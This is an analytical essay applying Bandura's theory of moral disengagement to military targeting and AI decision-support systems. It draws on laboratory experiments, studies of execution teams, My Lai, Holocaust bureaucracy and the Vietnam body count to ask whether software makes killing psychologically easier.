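# Moral Disengagement in Automated and Bureaucratic Killing

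## What is moral disengagement, and how does a target become a strike?

Moral disengagement is a term from psychology for the ways people do harm without the guilt their own moral standards would normally bring. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, developed the idea over several decades and applied it to terrorists, executioners, arms dealers and, late in his career, American drone strikes. It bears on military killing because modern armed forces divide the work among many people. Planners, lawyers, damage estimators and commanders all play a part between the analyst who first notices a building and the crew that bombs it, and few of them will ever see the place. Software now does some of this work, searching surveillance data and proposing which buildings or people to attack.

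### Bandura's eight mechanisms

In Bandura's account, people acquire standards of right and wrong as they grow up, then judge their own conduct against them and feel pride or contempt. He calls these reactions self-sanctions. They mostly work in advance, because people who expect to despise themselves for a cruelty do not commit it. But Bandura (1999) argued in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* that self-sanctions operate only when something activates them. A person can keep all his standards without applying them in a particular case, so two people with the same standards may behave quite differently. His clearest example was military training, which he wrote turns civilians into fighters by changing the moral meaning of killing, without altering their personalities or moral standards.

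Bandura listed eight mechanisms and sorted them by what they act on: the conduct, the agent, the consequences or the victim.

Three of them change how the conduct looks. Moral justification presents a harmful act as serving a worthy purpose, as when a boy who hits a classmate says he was defending a friend. Euphemistic labeling replaces plain words with neutral or technical ones. Government agencies in Bandura's collection, for example, described firing people as giving them a "career alternative enhancement". Grammar can have the same effect. Bandura quotes a driver who told the police that a telephone pole had been approaching and had struck his car as he tried to swerve. Advantageous comparison sets the act beside something worse, as when an employee who pads his expenses by fifty dollars thinks of the executive who stole a million. In war, the comparison is often with a predicted harm.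 People judge that only violence will work and that it will prevent more suffering than it causes. Bandura thought such predictions were easily biased, because the future is uncertain and a preference for force affects how people estimate the threat.

Two mechanisms obscure a person's responsibility for an act. Displacement of responsibility treats one's act as someone else's decision, as when a bank clerk turns down a desperate family and says that head office made the rule. Bandura had in mind human superiors with the authority to take the blame, and it is an open question whether a computer program can fill that role. Diffusion of responsibility spreads an act over so many people or steps that no one feels responsible, as when five members of a committee vote to dismiss a colleague and each thinks the other four would have done it anyway. Dividing the labor has a similar effect. Bandura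 (2002) observed in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* that when a task is cut into small parts, each part seems harmless, and each worker's attention moves from the meaning of the whole to the details of their own job.

In distortion of consequences, people ignore, minimize or dispute the harm they cause. A shoplifter does this when he tells himself that a big store will never notice the loss. Distortion is easier when the harm is distant, delayed or out of sight, because such harm arouses little distress. Bandura thought disengagement was easiest for people in the middle of a chain of command, who neither make the decision nor carry it out.

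The last two mechanisms concern the victim. Dehumanization means seeing people as animals or objects that lack human qualities. A landlord who calls his tenants vermin, for example, finds it easier to leave their heating broken. Attribution of blame means holding victims responsible for what happens to them, as when a driver who has screamed at a cyclist insists that the cyclist provoked him. People can also blame circumstances and see themselves as forced to act.

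Bandura regarded justification, euphemism and comparison, taken together, as the most powerful mechanisms of moral disengagement. As he restated in *Disengaging morality from robotic war* (2017), they engage a person's morality in the mission while disengaging it from the execution. For example, a bomber pilot who believes that tonight's raid will save his own city has a moral motive to fly well and fewer scruples about the people under the bombs. Displacing responsibility removes a reason to refuse, but a pilot who merely thinks that his commander will answer for the raid gains no motive to fly well. Bandura pointed out that functionaries who disowned all responsibility would do their duties only when told to. He therefore separated duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions, and argued that the best functionaries are conscientious toward their superiors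 but feel no personal responsibility for the harm.

The pilot may still be right, since Bandura accepted that nations may defend themselves by force, and a raid may really save a city. The theory is therefore awkward to apply to war. Bandura wrote of "inhumane" and "reprehensible" conduct, but the killer's society permits and often honors most killing in war. To call a soldier or an intelligence officer morally disengaged, one has to show that his own standards would have condemned the act if he had looked at it squarely. Psychologists also disagree about whether the mechanisms come before the harm or only excuse it afterwards.

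The mechanisms work together and take hold gradually. Bandura's example is a prison guard who took part in 126 executions by gas. The guard only strapped the convicts' legs to the chair, so he did not regard himself as the executioner. He received an extra $35 each time, which he called a lot of money for baby-sitting. Early on he would think about the dead after he got home, but by the end it was just another job to him. The prison, not the guard, had divided the tasks in the way that made this possible. Bandura made the same point about drone warfare, arguing that much of moral disengagement is built into the hierarchical structure of organizations and does not occur only in individual minds.

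### One building, from suspicion to strike

Armed forces organize their killing through the targeting cycle, the sequence of steps by which a military finds, approves, strikes and assesses a target. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the manual of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, divides the cycle into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of available weapons, the commander's decision, execution and assessment. Allied forces use similar models. The phases overlap, and a target may pass through some of them several times.

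Three rules of the law of war apply throughout. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. Precaution requires them to take constant care to spare civilians, for instance by checking the target and choosing the weapon and timing that endanger civilians least. Proportionality forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

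Suppose an air force wants to stop an enemy from firing rockets, and its commander has made the supply of rocket parts a priority. A furniture workshop stands on the edge of a town, forty meters from a block of flats. Analysts notice that trucks from a known arms depot call there at night, and they nominate the workshop as a target. American doctrine defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that the military is considering for possible action, so the files describe the workshop by what it does for the enemy. NATO's broader definition names persons and groups of people alongside structures and areas, so a person can be targeted through the same procedure. Other analysts then vet the intelligence. The staff validate the target by checking that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and with the rules of engagement,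 the force's own orders on when it may fire.

Decision-support systems, programs that propose or rank targets for people to approve, now matter most in this early part of the cycle. A program with access to months of imagery, phone locations and intercepted calls can pick out the workshop because the traffic around it resembles the traffic around known depots, before any analyst has considered it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites reports that militaries already use such systems to nominate and prioritize targets. A system can also mark a person as a potential target if their pattern of life, the routine that surveillance has recorded, correlates with that of known suspects. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting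 Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) similarly judge from reports about the Israeli army in Gaza, including its Lavender and Gospel systems, that software has moved into the core tasks of identifying, selecting and nominating targets.

If the nomination survives, the staff assemble a target package. It holds the coordinates and photographs of the workshop, the intelligence on what happens inside, and an explanation of how destroying it would serve the commander's aim. Specialists choose the bomb, fuse and aim point. Software is used here too, and one American start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps planners choose the munition. A military lawyer reviews the file and advises on whether the workshop is a lawful target, whether the plan takes enough care and what the rules of engagement allow, but the commander makes the decision.

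Both of them need to know what the bomb would do to the flats, and American forces use a fixed method for this, the collateral damage estimate. Analysts compare the surroundings with a no-strike list of protected places, including medical, religious, educational and cultural sites. They then work through up to five levels of analysis, set out in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015). The early levels cover how far the weapon's effects reach and how to reduce them. At the fifth, the analyst estimates casualties using population density tables and a casualty factor for the type of weapon. Newer editions have replaced the 2015 text, and the syllabus for the five-day course that qualifies analysts cites one from July 2024 (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026).

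Suppose the analyst expects six civilian deaths from the bomb in the package, and two from a smaller one with a delayed fuse that bursts inside the workshop. The rule of precaution requires switching to the smaller bomb if it will still do the job. American commanders must also apply the estimate when they judge whether two deaths would be proportionate, but the law sets no number, and the method does not define what counts as excessive.

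The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, now approves, postpones or refuses the strike. If the estimate exceeds a certain figure, the file may go to a higher headquarters. Once approved, the workshop goes on a prioritized list, and staff assign it an aircraft and a bomb, sometimes using software that compares courses of action or shows which weapons are available. A crew plans the flight and drops the bomb. If the target were a person or a vehicle, a program might also track it until the attack. Finally, analysts study the footage to judge whether the strike worked, and programs that detect damage in images can help them.

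That is deliberate targeting, in which the staff know of a target beforehand and schedule an attack on it. If a rocket launcher pulled up outside the workshop this afternoon, they would switch to dynamic targeting, the procedure for targets of opportunity that appear within the current period of operations, usually 24 hours. They would then have to make the same judgments about identity, law and civilian harm before the launcher moved.

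### Decision support and autonomous weapons

All the programs in the workshop's story are decision-support systems. Militaries have used such systems for decades, including programs that calculate how far an aircraft can fly from its fuel and speed. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, distinguish systems that describe a situation, systems that predict (whether a man belongs to an armed group, for instance) and systems that prescribe a course of action, though many do more than one of these. Older systems follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input. Newer ones extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and their users often cannot trace how they produced a given output. Militaries have used these newer systems at scale. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, cites press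 reports that one of them, the American military's Maven Smart System, was a key enabler of the sustained, rapid targeting in the American operation Epic Fury.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some classifications include landmines, so a weapon need not use artificial intelligence to count as autonomous. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support by the kind of decision people make. Those who field an autonomous weapon decide in advance and in general terms, for example on a type of vehicle, an area and a span of hours, and the weapon applies that decision to whatever it meets. Those who use decision support decide on a specific target, such as a particular workshop tonight. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it attacks the bus unless something stops it,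 whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system kills nobody until a person accepts the output and acts on it.

The same weapon can belong to either category. The American Patriot air-defense missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Near the end of the targeting cycle, the category may therefore depend on a setting and on the orders in force that day.

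Having a person involved doesn't guarantee much judgment either. Nadibaidze and colleagues object that the word "support" assumes a benefit to the decision-maker, when the person who approves the output may do little more than rubber-stamp it, especially when events move fast. Blanchard and Bruun therefore want safeguards for these systems to focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. In the workshop example, that depends on whether the analyst who vets the nomination has the time and independent evidence to discover, for example, that the trucks were delivering timber.

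## Does moral disengagement cause harm, or only excuse it afterwards?

Bandura's theory requires moral disengagement to come before the harm. But people also excuse things they have already done, and those excuses sound the same. A sergeant who says that everyone in the house was a fighter may have believed it before he called in the strike, or he may have settled on it that night. If excuses come first, an armed force could change what its members are willing to do by changing its vocabulary or division of labor. If they come only afterwards, the same changes might affect how staff feel about the strikes but not how many they approve.

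### Harm in the laboratory

Experiments are the best way to settle whether moral disengagement comes before harm or after it, because the experimenter controls the order. In 1975 Bandura, Underwood and Fromson recruited participants for what they presented as a study of how punishment by electric shock affects people's decisions. According to Webber (2014), in *The Role of Target “Humanness” on Killing*, the researchers pretended to leave a microphone on by accident and let participants overhear them discussing the people the participants were about to punish. Some participants heard that these people were perceptive and understanding, others heard that they were "an animalistic, rotten bunch", and the rest heard nothing about their character. The researchers also varied whether participants were individually responsible for the shock level or shared the responsibility with a group.

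Participants punished the "animalistic" people significantly more harshly, especially when they shared responsibility. In a second experiment, they did so especially when the shocks were failing to correct behavior.

The participants heard the remark before they had shocked anyone, so it cannot have been an excuse for something they had done. The experiment is good evidence that a demeaning description can cause harm, and that sharing responsibility makes the harm worse. It is weaker evidence that either one did this by switching off self-reproach. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) conceded that researchers had "presumed rather than assessed" this step in the laboratory studies. A participant who heard scientists call a group rotten might have concluded that the scientists wanted severe punishment, or that mild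 shocks would not work on such people. The second explanation is hard to separate from Bandura's own, since he counted the belief that some people respond only to harsh treatment as part of dehumanization.

Webber tried to observe moral disengagement leading to killing. In four laboratory experiments, he used a task in which people killed insects, and he varied how human the insects seemed. When the insects seemed less human, participants were more willing to volunteer for the killing, killed more insects and felt less guilty, although the findings were not consistent across experiments. They also found it easier to justify the killing as moral, and this statistically accounted for the effects. But Webber controlled only the descriptions of the insects, not the participants' justifications, so his evidence for that link is correlational. Most people also have few scruples about killing an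 insect, which leaves little self-reproach for moral disengagement to suppress.

Neither set of experiments closely resembles the work of a targeting cell. The participants in 1975 had no military training, no rules of engagement and no enemy, and they chose the strength of a punishment, whereas targeting staff decide whether to approve a killing. They also had no software recommending a shock level, a gap that more recent experiments with soldiers and AI advice address. But ordinary people did treat strangers more cruelly after overhearing a single remark, without any hatred or long indoctrination, and that finding is still relevant to intelligence officers, who hear far more than one such remark.

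### What a questionnaire can measure

Researchers needed a measure of disengagement to study the step that the shock experiment left out. Bandura built one with three colleagues at the University of Rome. They tested draft statements on 815 schoolchildren and kept 32, four for each of the eight mechanisms. Then 799 pupils aged 10 to 15, from four schools near Rome, marked how far they agreed with each statement on a three-point scale. The moral psychology course notes *Moral Disengagement* reproduce an item for each mechanism. One for moral justification was "It is alright to lie to keep your friends out of trouble." Pupils also considered whether slapping and shoving someone is just a way of joking (euphemistic labeling) and whether children who live under bad conditions can be blamed for behaving aggressively (displacement of responsibility).

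Bandura and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying tendencies behind many answers. They found a single factor, meaning that children who accepted one kind of excuse tended to accept the rest. If the eight mechanisms were separate habits of mind, the answers would have fallen into eight clusters. A child who agreed with one statement blaming victims would have agreed with the others, but would have been no more likely than other children to accept euphemisms. The researchers therefore added all 32 answers into one score, which measures a general readiness to accept such excuses.

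The factor was also weak. It accounted for 16.2 percent of the variance in pupils' answers. The rest came from other things, such as inattention or a pupil's views on lying in particular. The scale's reliability was .82, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers, but a long questionnaire can reach that figure with loosely related questions. With 32 items, .82 implies an average correlation between items of only about 0.12.

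A single factor doesn't refute the theory, since Bandura always held that the mechanisms work together. The course notes treat the same finding among African Americans in single-parent families as support for the questionnaire. But a single factor limits what one can say about any one mechanism. Bandura and colleagues thought that moral justification and contempt for victims contributed most to bad conduct, though their scale does not separate the eight mechanisms cleanly enough to make that ranking firm. The list is better treated as a classification of excuses. A different kind of evidence is needed to tell whether an officer who defers to a superior is doing something psychologically different from one who spreads the blame among colleagues.

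Children's moral disengagement scores did correlate with their conduct. Bandura and colleagues asked parents, teachers and classmates about each child, as well as the child, so that the results wouldn't rest only on self-reports. High scorers were more aggressive, broke more rules, felt less guilt and were less helpful to others. The researchers fitted these results to a model in which disengagement leads to harmful behavior, partly by reducing guilt and sympathy, and estimated the strength of each link. They took the direction of the links from Bandura's theory and from earlier tests of some of them. Because they collected all the answers within several days, they could not tell whether the disengagement or the harmful behavior came first. Children who hit others may learn only afterwards to excuse it as a joke.

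### The people who carry out executions

Prison staff who carry out executions are more like soldiers than schoolchildren are, because the state orders the killing, the law permits it and a team divides the work. Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005), in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, compared three groups of staff in penitentiaries in three Southern states: the execution teams, the support teams who comfort the families of the victims and of the condemned prisoner, and guards with no part in executions. They interviewed nearly 250 people, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Stanford Psychologists Study Impact of Executions on Prison Staff*, and assessed them on all eight mechanisms of moral disengagement.

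The execution teams were the most likely to justify the death penalty on moral, social and economic grounds, to deny personal responsibility and to dehumanize the prisoners. The support teams rejected such reasoning, and the uninvolved guards rejected it less strongly. Bandura's encyclopedia entry *Moral Disengagement in State Executions* describes a team of five, each of whom straps down one part of the prisoner's body. A guard told the interviewers that the decision belonged to judges and juries: "It's not up to me to say yea or nay."

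The people with the most to excuse therefore made the most excuses, as Bandura would expect. Self-selection could produce the same result if prisons fill their execution teams with people who already believe in the death penalty and think little of murderers. Osofsky had earlier interviewed 50 death-row staff, from guards to the technicians who insert the needles, and Psychiatric News' *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers* reported that most of them worked there by choice. But the Death Penalty Information Center's *Hidden Casualties* reports that two members of South Carolina's execution team sued their department, alleging that it had pressured them into taking part.

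Bandura's best reply to the self-selection argument comes from the support staff, who became more disengaged as they took part in more executions. Their job was to comfort people, so a taste for executing prisoners does not explain the change. However, staff who remained troubled may have left, so that only the untroubled took part in many executions. Bandura thought the support staff changed because they had listened to families describe how brutally the prisoners had killed, but a change of that kind may not be moral disengagement. A chaplain who hears such an account learns something true about the crime, and if he then decides that the sentence is just, he may have changed his mind for a reason he would defend in any setting.

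The interviews also took place after the killings. Some executioners said their reactions had faded, and one said that his first execution had really affected him but that the next two or three had not. He found this disturbing, saying, "It affected me that it didn't affect me." His account does not fit the simple version of the theory, in which disengagement makes the act possible. His conscience troubled him at the first execution, but he took part anyway and stopped minding only afterwards.

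Some members of execution teams may never stop feeling distress about their work. Nine former corrections officials in Oklahoma told the state's attorney general that team members face a higher risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, suicide and substance abuse, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. *It's Not Gonna Leave Any Scars* (Chiappetta and Johnson, 2021) rereads three well-known works on executioners and treats what team members said as responses to trauma. On that reading, a guard who says he turns his work on and off like a switch is coping with distress, which suggests that disengagement had not already spared him from it. Drone crews who suffer after their strikes raise the same doubt about whether disengagement protected them.

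This study is the most relevant of these to war, because its subjects actually killed people on orders, within an institution that had divided up the task. The main difference from military targeting is that an execution team knows exactly whom it is killing. A court has convicted the prisoner, he is strapped to a table and his death endangers no bystanders. Targeting staff have to judge who is in a building and how many of them are civilians, so a staff officer can deceive himself about facts that an executioner already knows.

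### When the excuse may be an honest reason

McAlister, Bandura and Owen were surveying randomly chosen Americans by telephone about military force when the attacks of 11 September 2001 interrupted them. They resumed the survey, and in 2006 published a comparison of the answers from before and after the attacks. Disengagement, measured with 11 questions, was higher after the attacks. People with higher scores more strongly supported immediate strikes on suspected terrorist bases and bombing Iraq. The researchers concluded that disengagement "completely mediated" the effect of the attacks on support for force, meaning that once they took a person's score into account, answering before or after 11 September made no further difference to that person's support.

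This result is impressive only if the questions measure disengagement. One question scored people as more disengaged if they agreed that military force is justified when it prevents more suffering than it causes. In *Moral Disengagement as a Psychological Construct*, a critical review of Bandura's book on the subject, Dahl and Waltzer (2018) object that a person may simply believe this. They find it hard to imagine anyone losing self-respect by saying that the Allied landing in France in 1944 was morally warranted. The question also overlaps with support for air strikes, which weakens the claim about mediation. Someone who has just watched thousands of people die may well conclude that force would now prevent more suffering than it causes, and that conclusion is already most of the argument for air strikes.

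Dahl and Waltzer extend the objection to the theory as a whole. Moral principles conflict, and people often break one to keep another, as when someone lies to save a life. Children and adults make such exceptions even in invented stories, where they have no self-image to protect. They may also feel uneasy about these exceptions. In research by Dahl and his colleagues, people who accepted sacrificing one life to save five often remained torn about their answer. Dahl and Waltzer also distrust Bandura's collection of public excuses from gun advocates and tobacco executives, because people who are defending themselves rarely voice their doubts. The same skepticism applies to interviews with executioners and to what officers tell journalists about strikes they approved.

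Bandura could answer that he never regarded every justification of force as disengagement, and that his scale measures more than moral reasoning. The children near Rome who scored high on it were more aggressive and less kind, which one would not expect if they had only weighed their principles carefully. *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force*, Reichert's review of twelve articles, describes an experiment in which making people more aware of their moral identity tended to neutralize the effect of disengagement. If supporters of war had already fully consulted their consciences, the reminder should have changed little. But the reminded participants may just have given the answers that seemed kinder.

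Neither side can tell a sincere reason from a convenient one in a single case, but sincere and self-serving planners would treat evidence differently. A planner who honestly believes that a strike will prevent more suffering than it causes has a motive to find out how many people it killed, since a high figure would show that he was wrong. A planner who relies on the same belief to feel better has a motive not to ask, and he will probably reject the argument when the enemy uses it. Questionnaires that record only agreement with the argument don't measure these differences.

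Reichert found that disengagement and support for force rise together across studies, but judged that the researchers had shown only correlation because they relied too heavily on surveys and did not control for other influences. McAlister was an author of seven of the twelve articles. One randomized experiment found that persuasive messages could shift attitudes to military force, at least for a short time, which suggests that arguments can come before support. For warfare, all this work bears mainly on whether a public will permit a campaign, since the people surveyed by telephone were not choosing which bombs to use.

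### Killing more than once

Cause and excuse are easiest to tell apart when a person does a single harmful thing. When someone does harm repeatedly, an excuse for one act can help cause the next. A targeting officer may approve strikes every day, and the excuse he finds on Monday night can help him approve more on Tuesday. The executioner who stopped minding after his first execution seems to have gone through something like this, although we can't tell from what he said whether he excused the first death to himself or merely got used to killing. Webber describes dehumanization as a tool that groups use before a conflict to make violence acceptable and afterwards to justify what they did.

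The laboratory studies cover people's first harmful acts, and the prison interviews cover people who had been doing the work for some time. Neither followed the same people from the first stage to the second. To do that, researchers would need records made at the time of each decision, showing how long an officer spent on a target file, what he asked to see and whether he ever refused. If his checks got shorter before he had approved any strikes, the excuses would look like a cause. If they got shorter with each strike, the killing itself would probably have led him to check less.

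## How did bureaucracies make killing easier before machines recommended targets?

States organized killing through offices, files and quotas for decades before software proposed any targets, so the effects of those methods alone cannot be attributed to the software. The best-studied cases are the Holocaust and the American war in Vietnam. Neither is morally equivalent to a lawful air strike, but historians and psychologists know far more about the people who killed in them than about people who work in targeting cells today.

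### Kelman at My Lai

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, studied massacres in which soldiers or police kill defenseless civilians and the authorities order or tolerate it. He looked for conditions that weaken conscience, whereas others had looked for a motive strong enough to overpower it, such as sadism or hatred. He named three conditions: authorization, routinization and dehumanization. In *The My Lai Massacre*, Kelman and Hamilton (1989) applied them to the killing of as many as 500 unarmed Vietnamese villagers by an American infantry company on 16 March 1968.

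Authorization means that a legitimate authority orders, encourages or merely permits the violence. Subordinates then judge themselves by whether they have obeyed instead of asking whether the act is right. The orders at My Lai were vague. The officer who planned the operation apparently wrote nothing down, and he gave little or no instruction about civilians because he expected them to be at the market. Lieutenant William Calley, the only man convicted, testified that the army had taught him to assume that every order was legal and, if he doubted one, to carry it out first and complain afterwards.

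Routinization turns killing into the steps of a job. People make fewer decisions, so moral questions have fewer chances to arise, and their attention narrows to the details, as Bandura also observed. Routinization also works between offices, as people in each office see the others processing papers diligently and conclude that the enterprise must be proper. Kelman and Hamilton thought that routinization worked best on people who kill from a distance, at a desk or in the cockpit of a bomber.

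They used "dehumanization" to mean that killers stop seeing victims as individuals who make their own choices, and as members of a community whose people care for one another. Calley testified that he had not thought in terms of men, women and children. "They were all classified the same," he said, as enemy soldiers.

These processes overlap with Bandura's mechanisms, but Bandura describes someone who would reproach himself and finds a way to avoid it. In Kelman's account, an organization can arrange the work so that officials seldom have occasion to reproach themselves. An official who sees nothing to excuse may report no excuses in an interview or questionnaire. Kelman and Hamilton also explained why people continue once they have begun. The fear that an act is criminal may keep someone from taking part at first, but once he has, the same fear gives him a reason to defend it.

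My Lai fits this scheme only loosely, because the soldiers were angry before the killing began. The company had held a funeral the day before for a sergeant killed by a booby trap, and many of the men wanted revenge. Kelman and Hamilton, however, treated the soldiers' rage mainly as a product of the killing that helped them explain to themselves what they were doing. Some men also had moral qualms despite being authorized to kill. Private Paul Meadlo wept as he fired. Private James Dursi refused a direct order to shoot. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot outside Calley's chain of command, landed to protect some of the villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked.

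### Offices that never saw a victim

The political scientist Raul Hilberg applied the study of administration to the Holocaust in *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961), describing a "machinery of destruction" staffed by the Nazi party, the civil service, the army and industry. According to *The Development of Holocaust Research*, he divided its work into four steps: definition, expropriation, concentration and annihilation. Each step prepared the next. Officials could not confiscate Jewish property systematically until lawyers had settled who counted as a Jew, and people who had already lost their homes and livelihoods were easier to deport.

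Most of the participants in the Holocaust kept doing the kind of work they had always done. Hilberg's index lists officials of the finance, labor and food ministries, managers at the chemical firm I.G. Farben, and an employee of the Berlin pawnshop that handled victims' jewelry. In later research he found that the German railways charged the SS for deportees as passengers, at the third-class rate, with half fare for children under ten.

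In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the Polish-born sociologist Zygmunt Bauman drew on Hilberg and Kelman to argue that bureaucracy produces moral indifference in the normal course of its work. When labor is divided, a conscientious railway official, much like Bandura's good functionary, worries about errors in the timetable rather than about the passengers. Officials also describe people by the figures their work requires, so a railway manager deals in tonnes and kilometers whatever the cargo. Bauman thought that hatred could not have replaced such an organization, because mobs tire. The pogrom of November 1938 killed about a hundred Jews, and even if repeated daily, a pogrom of that size would have taken more than 160 years to kill six million.

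Bauman also held that moral feeling depends on closeness, and experimental evidence supports this. Bandura cites Stanley Milgram's studies, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger electric shocks, and fewer obeyed as the stranger's pain became more evident.

The evidence that the officials were indifferent is weaker. Berg (2011) points out that Hilberg set out to reconstruct events exclusively from the perpetrators' documents. A file may record that an official processed a form without protest, but it won't show whether he was indifferent, frightened or pleased. The files also give a partial picture of how people died. Schlott, in *With a Penetrating Gaze from the Sidelines*, recounts the destruction of the Jewish community of Buczacz, a town in what is now Ukraine. Killers shot hundreds of people there, and in the last campaign they beat 600 to death in the streets. Such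 face-to-face killings happened all over occupied Eastern Europe.

### Men who could refuse, and a man who wanted to go on

Christopher Browning studied one group of these killers, Reserve Police Battalion 101, in *Ordinary Men* (1992). The battalion had nearly 500 men from Hamburg, many of them middle-aged. In July 1942, before their first massacre, in the Polish village of Józefów, their commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to taking part. About a dozen stepped forward. The others rounded up the village's Jews and shot about 1,500 of them in the woods. Each shooter walked beside his victim and fired at close range. More men dropped out during the day, and Browning estimated that 10 to 20 percent of those assigned to shoot avoided it.

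Bauman's account can't explain Józefów, where the men saw their victims' faces and knew what the work was for. Browning thought most of them went along because they did not want to leave an ugly job to their comrades, deferred to authority, and shared the regime's contempt for Jews. Daniel Goldhagen used the same battalion's records to argue that hatred of Jews was enough to explain the killings.

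The commanders' next steps support a weaker version of Bauman's claim, in which dividing the labor makes killing easier but is not required for it. Many men had come back from the woods badly shaken. In later operations, auxiliaries from the SS training camp at Trawniki did much of the shooting, and the battalion often only had to force people onto trains bound for the gas chambers of Treblinka. The men found this much easier. By Browning's count, the battalion eventually shot at least 38,000 Jews and deported 45,000.

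Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organized the deportations from an office in Berlin, was long the standard example of an indifferent bureaucrat. That picture comes from Hannah Arendt, who reported on his 1961 trial in Jerusalem and saw a thoughtless careerist. Kelman and Hamilton cite her for the claim that he felt no passionate hatred of Jews. Yaacov Lozowick, the chief archivist of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, wrote a book to refute her. *No Middle Ground for Eichmann*, Yad Vashem's review of the book, quotes Browning's description of it as a polemic, by which he meant a rigorously argued one.

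Bettina Stangneth added evidence in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), a study of the interviews Eichmann gave to a sympathetic journalist in Argentina in 1957. In them he said he regretted not having killed all the Jews within reach. He had reason to boast to fellow Nazis, and later, on trial for his life, to pose as a clerk, so his conduct is better evidence than either account. In July 1944, after Hungary's ruler had stopped the deportations, Eichmann's staff kept the leaders of Budapest's Jewish council in their office all day so that nobody could raise the alarm while one more train left. This effort suggests that he did more than process paperwork.

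Kelman (2005) argued in *The policy context of torture* that people can be eager and inventive and still commit what he called crimes of obedience, provided they have good reason to think the authorities approve. That is plausible. But if the theory fits both the weeping Meadlo and the eager Eichmann, it explains when an institution will get people to kill and explains little about their consciences.

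Eichmann may not have been morally disengaged, if his own standards never condemned the killing. Some experimental evidence supports treating convinced killers separately. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham) reports five experiments in which dehumanizing people made others readier to harm them for practical gain, but not to commit violence they believed was right. The indifference Bauman described therefore probably fits the railway clerks better than Eichmann. But the deportations needed both Eichmann's initiative and the clerks' indifference, because he could have achieved little if the clerks had refused to run the trains.

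### When the count becomes the goal

Armies kept score of killing before they had computers. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) cites the British drives against Boer guerrillas in South Africa around 1900, which the army organized like a sporting shoot and judged by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. The United States did this on a larger scale in Vietnam. Robert McNamara, who had run the Ford Motor Company before he became secretary of defense, believed that enough data would make war rational and controllable. The United States relied mainly on the body count, the number of enemy dead, assuming that a high enough number would bring victory.

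The body count was supposed to show how fast the enemy was losing men, which it could do only if the dead were enemy soldiers and units reported them truthfully. Once superiors judged units by the count, officers had a reason to raise it by any available means. Killing civilians could raise it because the military commonly recorded any Vietnamese its forces killed as Viet Cong. Kelman and Hamilton point out that it was therefore not wholly bizarre for Calley to believe he was doing what a good officer should. Wayne Smith, an American medic, called the system "a real incentivizing of death."

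By nightfall on 16 March, the official tally for the operation was 128 Viet Cong dead and three weapons captured, or one weapon for about every 43 bodies. Direct commanders announced a victory even though they had Thompson's complaint and other first-hand reports. The figures made the falsehood fairly easy to spot, but everyone in the chain of command wanted a high count. A limit on expected civilian deaths, by contrast, uses numbers to cap harm instead of rewarding it.

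The body count gave officers who felt no hatred a professional reason to want more deaths, and keeping it took only pencils and radios. It was not the only cause of the massacre. The company also had vague orders and a dead sergeant to avenge.

### Are algorithms more of the same?

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who work on the ethics of military technology, place autonomous weapons in this history. They object to what they call intensified systematization, in which calculation, classification and optimization for killing override everything else. They argue that it degrades both the people killed, who die as members of a category, and the people who kill, who lose the chance to exercise judgment. They don't object to every system, since the laws of war are themselves a system, and they expressly deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide.

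They then apply Kelman's three processes to the weapons. Operators defer to a machine that seems neutral and cleverer than they are (authorization). Programmers, commanders and operators each do only part of the killing (routinization), and the target becomes a pattern in data (dehumanization). In *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, Renic and Schwarz extend the argument to the Gospel, the Israeli decision-support system. They doubt that people who receive targets so quickly will remain willing, or even able, to check them.

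Authorization is the weakest part of the argument. Unlike a program, a lieutenant colonel has the right to command, can punish refusal and may have to answer for his orders. Renic and Schwarz concede that no formal hierarchy is involved and say that the machine's authority comes from its apparent superiority. Experiments would be needed to show whether people defer to a program as they do to an officer, and their article reports none.

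The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might behave better than soldiers because they do not get angry or frightened or seek revenge, a view that Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) describes and disputes. Cases like My Lai support him. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* argues that because human combatants commit war crimes with frightening frequency, we should ask how machines compare with them. Renic and Schwarz reply, correctly, that some of history's worst killing was dispassionate, though this matters more for staff at desks than for soldiers under fire. But their notes also report that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces in Afghanistan. A machine that identified people more accurately could save lives without any compassion. Even Robert Sparrow, a prominent critic of these weapons, concedes in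 *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have usually admitted.

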